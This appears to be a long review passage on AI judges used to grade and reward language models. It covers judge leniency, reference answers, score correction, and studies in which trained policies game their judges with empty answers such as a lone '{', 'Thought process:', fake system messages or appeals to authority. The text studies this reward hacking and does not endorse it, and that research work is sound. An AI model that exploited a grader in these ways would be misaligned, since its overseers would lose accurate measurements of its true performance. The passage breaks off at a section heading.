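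Some judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on legal questions. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they considered correct, including some that were accurate but not specific enough for it. As a result, it accepted 62% of the tested system's answers, while people accepted 72%. A developer therefore has to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on each task.

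### Why a judge can do well on pairs and badly on single answers

A judge can rank answers correctly and still pass wrong ones because its threshold for acceptance is far too low. Suppose it internally rates a correct answer 9 out of 10 and a wrong one 8, and accepts anything rated 7 or more. It will pick the correct answer when shown the two together, but accept both when it grades them separately.

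A second answer also helps the judge locate errors. If one solution gives 42 and the other 48, at least one is wrong, and the judge can start by checking the step where they diverge. When grading a single answer, the judge has to find any error without that comparison.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same generosity in 12 judges that rated single responses to 5,000 sampled prompts. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most responses seemed strong on their own. Showing a judge two responses together can reduce the problem.

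Both studies above tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It chose the correct answer in 83.8% of JudgeBench pairs but missed almost half of the invalid programming feedback. The tasks were too different to show how much of this gap comes from judging answers one at a time. Still, a good score on pairs doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject wrong answers when it sees them individually, as it would in many training programs.

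### What a reference answer adds

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, each of which took about an hour to create and verify. Six models answered these and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three experts graded every response, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The study excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

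Five of the models then judged answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. All five agreed more closely with the experts when they had the human-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with that reference than the much stronger GPT-4o could without one.

A judge's own answer is a good reference only when it is correct. When GPT-4o judged pairs of responses using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. This limits the fix from the original MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers after first solving the problem itself. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

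They also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

These values have a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance. Whether the reference is correct matters more than who wrote it, and a wrong reference is worse than having none. A model can therefore draft the references for an expert to check, which is cheaper than having the expert write them.

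References also help on open-ended tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave 11 open judges references written by GPT-4o. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 79.4% to 84.6% across five datasets, and weaker judges gained more. Agreement between judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%, though a shared reference could raise agreement even if the reference is wrong.

A judge does not always follow the reference it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped references for ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. This would protect against a faulty reference, but it is a serious defect when the reference is right and the judge is out of date, for example about a law that changed after its training.

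How much a reference answer helps a judge also depends on how many answers are acceptable. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5.) Part of the gain arose simply because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors. The paper concludes that references do harm on such tasks, but this result was statistically significant under only one of its two scoring methods.

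Mathematical proofs are hard to judge because a theorem can have many valid proofs, so a judge can't reject one for differing from the reference, and because a single invalid step can ruin an argument that reaches the right conclusion. JudgeBench provides little evidence of how well judges assess proofs because it checks final answers. RewardBench compares correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, and models scored up to 97% on its reasoning tasks. Tan and colleagues suspect that the scores are this high because developers widely train reward models on some of the same data. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that a judge could find the flaw in a new proof.

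### Correcting the score of a lenient judge

If a developer knows how often a judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can remove the average effect. Let *q* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *d* the share of wrong answers that it detects. The judge's false-positive rate is then 1 − *d* and its false-negative rate 1 − *a*, so the earlier formula for a judge's average reward gives *p*, the share of answers it accepts:

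*p* = (1 − *d*) + *q* × (*a* + *d* − 1)

Take a system that is right 60% of the time and a judge with *a* = 0.96 and *d* = 0.25:

*p* = 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.876

The system appears to be right 87.6% of the time. Solving the equation for *q* recovers the true figure:

*q* = (*p* + *d* − 1) / (*a* + *d* − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.6

The 0.21 is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. With this judge, a system that is always wrong would score 75% and a perfect one 96%. The correction divides by 0.21 to restore the full 0–100% range, which also multiplies any sampling error in *p* by about 4.8.

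With 1,000 judged answers, the standard error of the 87.6% is √(0.876 × 0.124 / 1,000), about 1.0 percentage point. The correction raises it to 5.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If people graded the same 1,000 answers without error, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The judge would need to grade about 10,000 answers to match that.

Having the judge grade more answers doesn't reduce errors in *a* and *d*. If the judge detects 30% of wrong answers but the developer assumes 25%, the corrected score is 50.5% instead of 60%. If the developer estimates the two rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers that people have labelled, the corrected score has a standard error of about 11 points, including the uncertainty in those estimates. If people graded 200 of the system's own answers instead, the standard error would be 3.5 points. With a judge this weak,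 the correction saves human effort only if the developer can reuse the same error rates for many systems.

Jain and colleagues aim for that kind of reuse. They fit the equation for *p* to all 196 combinations of system and judge at once, using the human labels to fix the error rates. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 points without any labelled systems, and was 1.2 points with five labelled systems and one held out. But the six systems were similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Guessing that each one matched the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

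Their simpler repair, a "minority veto", rejects any item that at least four of the 14 judges call invalid. It kept the error below 3 points for all six systems, but caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback. The estimated totals were still close because the veto also rejected some valid feedback, which nearly offset the invalid feedback it missed. At the same error rates, a system that was right only 60% of the time would appear to be right 85% of the time.

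### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that *a* and *d* stay the same from one system to the next. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to detect a mistake may depend on the type of mistake or the model that made it. If the veto had caught 30.9% of GPT-4's invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of its valid feedback, its estimate for GPT-4 would have been more than five points too high, almost twice the largest error they report. So the rates must have varied between systems, unless the figures come from different versions of the data.

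*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in its estimate of a system's quality and allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs. For example, a developer could measure them separately for short and long answers. This helps if a new system makes familiar kinds of mistakes in different proportions, but each group needs its own human labels.

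No set of past labels is enough once a developer optimises a system against the judge, because training can raise the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the system in the example is still right 60% of the time after training, but its wrong answers have become so persuasive that the judge detects only 5% of them. The judge now accepts 95.6% of all answers. With the old value of *d*, the corrected score is

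(0.956 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.98

The formula gives a result of 98% for a system that has not improved. If the judge accepted every wrong answer, the result would be 108%, which is impossible and would show that the rates were out of date. Because 98% is a possible score, the developer can find the error only by having people grade a fresh sample of the trained system's answers.

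## Empty answers marked correct, and predicting which one a model will exploit

When a program can't match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4, developers can have an AI judge compare answers with the reference answer instead. In 2025, two research groups found that such judges sometimes accept answers that contain nothing to compare, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

### Two training runs that went wrong

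Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, while a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged its answers against reference answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs were only "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

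Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar failure after improving a judge. The programs they tested for comparing mathematical answers almost never accepted wrong answers, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, usually because of an unfamiliar format. The researchers therefore had a small AI judge recheck every rejected answer, which raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

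They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of grading. Among answers the program had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But training against this more accurate judge produced a worse policy. After about 450 steps the reward jumped while correctness fell, according to GPT-4o's grading of answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The policy had begun answering with "{" or long strings of random characters. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 achieved by training with the program alone.

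One of the judge's written explanations shows how it came to accept "{" when the reference answer was 0.3. The judge filled in the reference answer, describing the policy's answer as "{0.3}", and then reasoned that a set containing only 0.3 is equivalent to the number itself.

In both runs, the evidence of failure came from outside the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a scorer checks each answer for correctness. Even a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients doesn't help a monitor detect exploitation unless the monitor also has other information about which answers are correct. A person who reads the answer "Thought process:" has that information, because they can see that it doesn't answer the question.

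A sudden drop in answer length is a useful warning, but not every exploit causes one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies trained against an overly generous scorer padded their answers with citations, but their word counts were similar to those of the other runs.

### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tested ten short strings, either punctuation or opening phrases, on five sets of questions. They prompted general-purpose judges to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete. The last three rows of the table show a small general-purpose model and two judges fine-tuned from it.

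| Judge | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average over all strings and question sets | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
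| Master-RM (7B) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's results matter for the other study too, because Huang and colleagues used its judgments as gold labels. It agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.93, but if it accepted some of the empty ones, the policy's true decline was steeper than the researchers measured.

The large Qwen model did much worse than the small one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare that solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

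The prompt probably also explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. Huang and colleagues found that the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted a lone symbol only 0.4% of the time, but their prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate depends on both the judge and its prompt, so a developer has to measure it with the exact prompt that training will use.

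Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### What retraining the judge achieved

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode". They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 existing examples of graded answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them appeared in its training data. Its kappa with people on ordinary answers was 0.90, so it had not simply become stricter.

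The 20,000 added truncated solutions account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average of 1.1%, so ordinary grading examples had removed most of the problem. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of what was left and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These tests used a fixed list of strings, but a policy in training can try any string. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against Master-RM, so it has not been shown to resist exploitation in use. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that a policy exploited even though the reward model had withstood gradient attacks, which use a model's internals to search for inputs that fool it.

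The evidence is somewhat better for xVerify, a judge that prints its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a version with 3 billion parameters, and over 550 steps the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, though this was a single run. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to steer the judge.

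### Exposure

Knowing which strings a judge accepts isn't enough to predict which of them a policy will find. Huang and colleagues' judge accepted lone symbols on 23.6% of 471 test problems before fine-tuning and on 29.5% after. Both versions look exploitable, but policies exploited only the fine-tuned one in training. The researchers suspected that their policies were too weak to exploit the original.

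*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) also examines only the scorer. Its method generates deliberately bad answers and compares the verdicts of a possibly faulty checking program with those of a stricter one. This can uncover many bugs before training starts, but a bug has no effect on training if the model being trained never writes an answer that triggers it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measure the policy as well as the judge. They define the exposure of a pattern, such as answering with a lone "{", as the number of rewarded answers that it should produce at each training step:

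exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them are "{", and the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time. The exposure is then 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded answers per step. If another pattern makes up 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.90, or about 0.7. The second pattern is the worse flaw in the judge, but the first earns rewards about nine times as often, so the policy should exploit that one first.

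The two measurements take little compute compared with training. Lyu and colleagues measured a judge's false-positive rate by submitting each pattern as the answer to the same 471 problems. They measured the propensities by having the starting policy answer 250 problems 16 times each, for a total of 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run.

### The test

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues' collection and one covering opening phrases such as "Thought process:". Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave 174,760 answers to candidate training problems, and only 19 matched a pattern. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03.

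The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with pattern strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so a pattern common in one version was rare in another. The judge's false-positive rate for each pattern stayed the same, so the researchers could isolate the effect of a change in propensity.

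The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, the three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- 9 runs used three further judges, on hard problems only, to see whether the results carried over.
- 3 control runs started from policies with no planted patterns.

Each run lasted 300 steps. At each step, the model gave eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, a separate program checked 200 sampled answers for errors, without affecting the reward. The researchers considered exploitation to have begun when accepted wrong answers of one pattern had risen by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

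Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern that the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Score | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC over the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers (lower = riskier) | – | 0.379 |

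AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate alone is good at separating patterns that a policy may exploit from those it won't. Exposure is much better at predicting which pattern the policy exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

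The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. The false-positive rate and exposure gave the same prediction in six runs, so the comparison between the two scores uses only the other six (p = 0.031).

The result also explains the puzzle from 2025. Lyu and colleagues included both versions of Huang and colleagues' judge. The fine-tuned version was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run with the original in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest level at which exploitation occurred in the main experiment.

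Higher exposure also brought earlier exploitation. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 first onsets is approximately

onset step = 281 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 6.5 gives an onset at about step 41, while an exposure of 0.7 gives one at about step 406, after the end of a 300-step run. Since the onset step is almost inversely proportional to exposure, a policy seems to need a roughly fixed number of rewards before a pattern's onset, though in practice that number ranged from 234 to 804.

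### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them, because a formula can fit finished runs well and still fail on new ones.

Six runs used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure and the other had a higher false-positive rate or propensity. For example, one policy produced "{" in 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.7%, but its judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Exposure was higher for "{", at 4.33 against 1.46, and the policy began exploiting "{" at step 40.

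| Predicted first pattern, and its rival | Exposure of each | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" over "Thought process:" | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| "{" over "Thought process:" | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Appeal to authority over unsupported claim | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Appeal to authority over unsupported claim | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
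| Unsupported claim over fake system message | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Unsupported claim over fake system message | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The predicted pattern came first in all six runs, and every onset fell inside its window. The windows are wide, though, and every onset came earlier than the central estimate, so the formula predicts which pattern will come first better than it predicts when. The researchers trained a policy only if its leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next, and they discarded four policies for which exposure and propensity did not disagree reliably enough. The six successes therefore show that exposure predicts which pattern comes first when one pattern has clearly more exposure than the others.

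The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. Exposure predicted the next exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two runs the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. Blocking patterns one at a time therefore helps a developer very little.

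### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

Twelve pairs of runs had the same judge and starting policy and differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and no pair showed exploitation only on easy problems. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely cause is the advantage formula of GRPO, the training method in these runs. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer receives

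advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

The 7 appears because these runs calculated the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of answers. When the judge accepts two of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.62. When it accepts five, the advantage is 0.72. The starting policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven, so fewer other answers were accepted alongside a "{" on hard problems. In the first ten steps, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

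The answers that the judge rejects matter as well, because their advantages are negative. Counting both cases, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly proportional to

(false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

A pattern therefore spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 63%, the result is +1.03 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, and −0.02 on easy problems, where it accepts about 64%. The judge still rewards the pattern often on easy problems, but it rewards ordinary attempts about as often, so training does not favor the pattern.

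The same formula explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. A fake system message had the highest exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message had almost no advantage and did not spread.

Multiplying the average advantage by propensity gives a score that accounts for difficulty. Lyu and colleagues report that this score raises the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it ranks the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. But they calculated it as a secondary analysis, and it missed one of the four blocked-pattern predictions too.

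By this formula, easy problems should slow exploitation but may not prevent it. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still has an average advantage of +0.54 on easy problems, about a third of its advantage on hard ones, so a run longer than 300 steps might have had a different result. The two sets of problems also came from different sources. The gap in advantage persisted when the researchers compared problems from one source alone, but they did not train policies on single-source problems.

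### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts only the first exploit because it describes the starting policy, which training then changes. In the run where exploitation of "{" began at step 40, "Thought process:" passed the same threshold at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end. Of the four two-pattern runs in which the pattern not exploited first had the higher false-positive rate, three ended with that pattern replacing the first.

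The average-advantage formula explains these reversals. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and the more common one was rewarded more often. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, the judge's rate for "{", so "{" no longer had an advantage. "Thought process:" still had one because the judge accepted it 86% of the time, but it could take over only because the policy still produced it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the other pattern, so the first exploit remained.

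The patterns that later took over in these three runs had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 before training, below the level at which any pattern started spreading in the main experiment. A developer who dealt only with patterns above that level would have missed them. False-positive rate may predict better than exposure which pattern takes over by the end of a long run, provided that the policy still produces that pattern.

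### Limits of the prediction

The three control runs, which had no planted patterns, showed no exploitation. A separate run against the fine-tuned judge, also without planted patterns, produced five pattern answers out of 76,800. The experiment therefore shows which pattern a policy exploits once it produces several of them, but provides little evidence about how a policy comes to produce them.

Other policies have started exploiting their judges without anyone deliberately planting the exploit. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed after at most 120,000 answers, not many more than in one of these controls, but it used a different and larger policy. A policy can also pick up such habits from training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting their scorer within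 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The timing formula probably applies only to the training settings it was fitted on. *SimHack* (2026) found that a higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. Policies with the same starting point began exploiting their scorer at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of answers sampled or the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues kept all of these fixed, so a developer with a different setup would need to refit the formula.

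Exposure also suits patterns that work on almost any question. A judge might have the same average false-positive rate but accept a different wrong number for each problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this difference with 64 prompts. The verifier accepts one wrong answer per prompt, and the experiment varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. The paper reports that sharing can suppress exploitation as well as amplify it, so the false-positive rate alone doesn't fully describe the errors that affect training.

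All of Lyu and colleagues' results come from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find a pattern that nobody thought to measure, and the audit would then not include that pattern's exposure.

The judges were mostly small too, though one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was from 2026. It accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and almost nothing else. Even at the highest propensity the researchers had measured for either pattern it accepted, exposure would have stayed below 0.17, so they did not train a policy against it.

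## Does a stronger judge resist? Training against judges on school mathematics

The most recent judge in Lyu and colleagues' study accepted almost no empty answers. An ordinary wrong mathematics solution is harder to reject because the judge has to find the mistake. To learn whether a stronger judge can keep finding mistakes throughout a training run, researchers have to track the true quality of the policy's answers alongside the reward.

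### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the usual method in 2022. Having people grade answers from every stage of every training run was too expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded its scores from both that model and the gold model.

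The researchers optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps whichever of *n* answers the small model scores highest. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

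A simple formula fitted the gold score for each method:

- **Best-of-*n*:** *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *R* is the average gold score minus the starting policy's score. The coefficient α sets how much true quality the policy gains per unit of *d*, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as *d* grows. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

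With best-of-*n*, true quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at α/β, twice as far. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. The small model's own score keeps rising after the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

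In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model let the policy move further before quality fell, because β was smaller for larger reward models while α was nearly the same for every size. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

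More preference data also makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true quality in a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimisation cannot raise the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest true gain grew roughly with √(ln *M*). The researchers increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, which raised √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

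A developer who uses a prompted AI judge has no such comparisons to add, and mainly has to choose which judge to use.

### Two small policies and eight judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested that choice on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively, after training on 2,000 worked solutions. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight problems per step. There was no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

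The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge received the problem and the solution, without a reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The reward was a number from 0 to 1, based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's output. To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each combination so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. A program also compared the answers with the reference, but the results did not affect the reward.

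In the table, AUC is the same measure as Lyu and colleagues' AUROC. It shows how well the judge's scores separated correct from wrong answers before training. Accuracy and acceptance come from the held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. The false-positive rates come from the policy's sampled answers, before training and over steps 101 to 150. All figures after training are averages of two to four runs.

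| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy | Answers accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
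| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% → 47% | not recorded | 55% → 99% |

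The share of the smaller policy's answers that the 3B Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer at the end, it also accepted at least 88% of the wrong ones.

The 7B Qwen judge did best. Neither policy lost or gained accuracy under it, but its false-positive rate on the smaller policy still rose from 16% to 47%. Wang also measured how much of the distance from its starting false-positive rate to 100% each judge had covered by steps 101 to 150. With the smaller policy, the figure was 37% for Qwen 7B, 67% for Llama 8B and 85% for OLMo-2 7B, so size alone does not explain Qwen's advantage. Within each family, though, the larger judge was fooled less.

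Unlike in the 2022 curves, true quality never clearly rose here. The largest average gain in any combination was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error for 200 problems.

### The control with true labels

The run might have been too short for the policies to improve under any reward. To check, Wang repeated the training with the program's verdict as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have improved.

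The judge therefore caused the larger policy's lack of progress, but it is unclear whether it also caused the smaller one's. The judges do appear to have caused the smaller policy's losses. On the 200 held-out problems, that policy was still at 32% after 150 steps with true labels, compared with 25% under the 3B Qwen judge and 2% under the 1B OLMo judge. The true-label control had only two runs per policy.

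A developer tracking accuracy on the training answers would have been misled. For the smaller policy under the 3B Qwen judge, this accuracy rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. The policy samples its training answers at temperature 1, while the held-out figures come from temperature 0, without random sampling. After 50 steps, its accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points at temperature 1 but by only 0.4 points at temperature 0. The policy was giving its already most likely answers more consistently, but not solving noticeably more problems. The same thing happened early in training with true labels.

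Training against a flawed judge does not always go this badly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies in a test set. The share of replies to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but a second safety model judged harmful fell in all 11 runs that based the reward on Jev's probability, significantly in seven of them. It rose in both runs that rounded the reward to 0 or 1. A policy can easily learn to earn a safety reward by refusing, without exploiting the judge's errors, but a weak policy has no similar option on mathematics problems it cannot solve.

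### What the accepted mistakes look like

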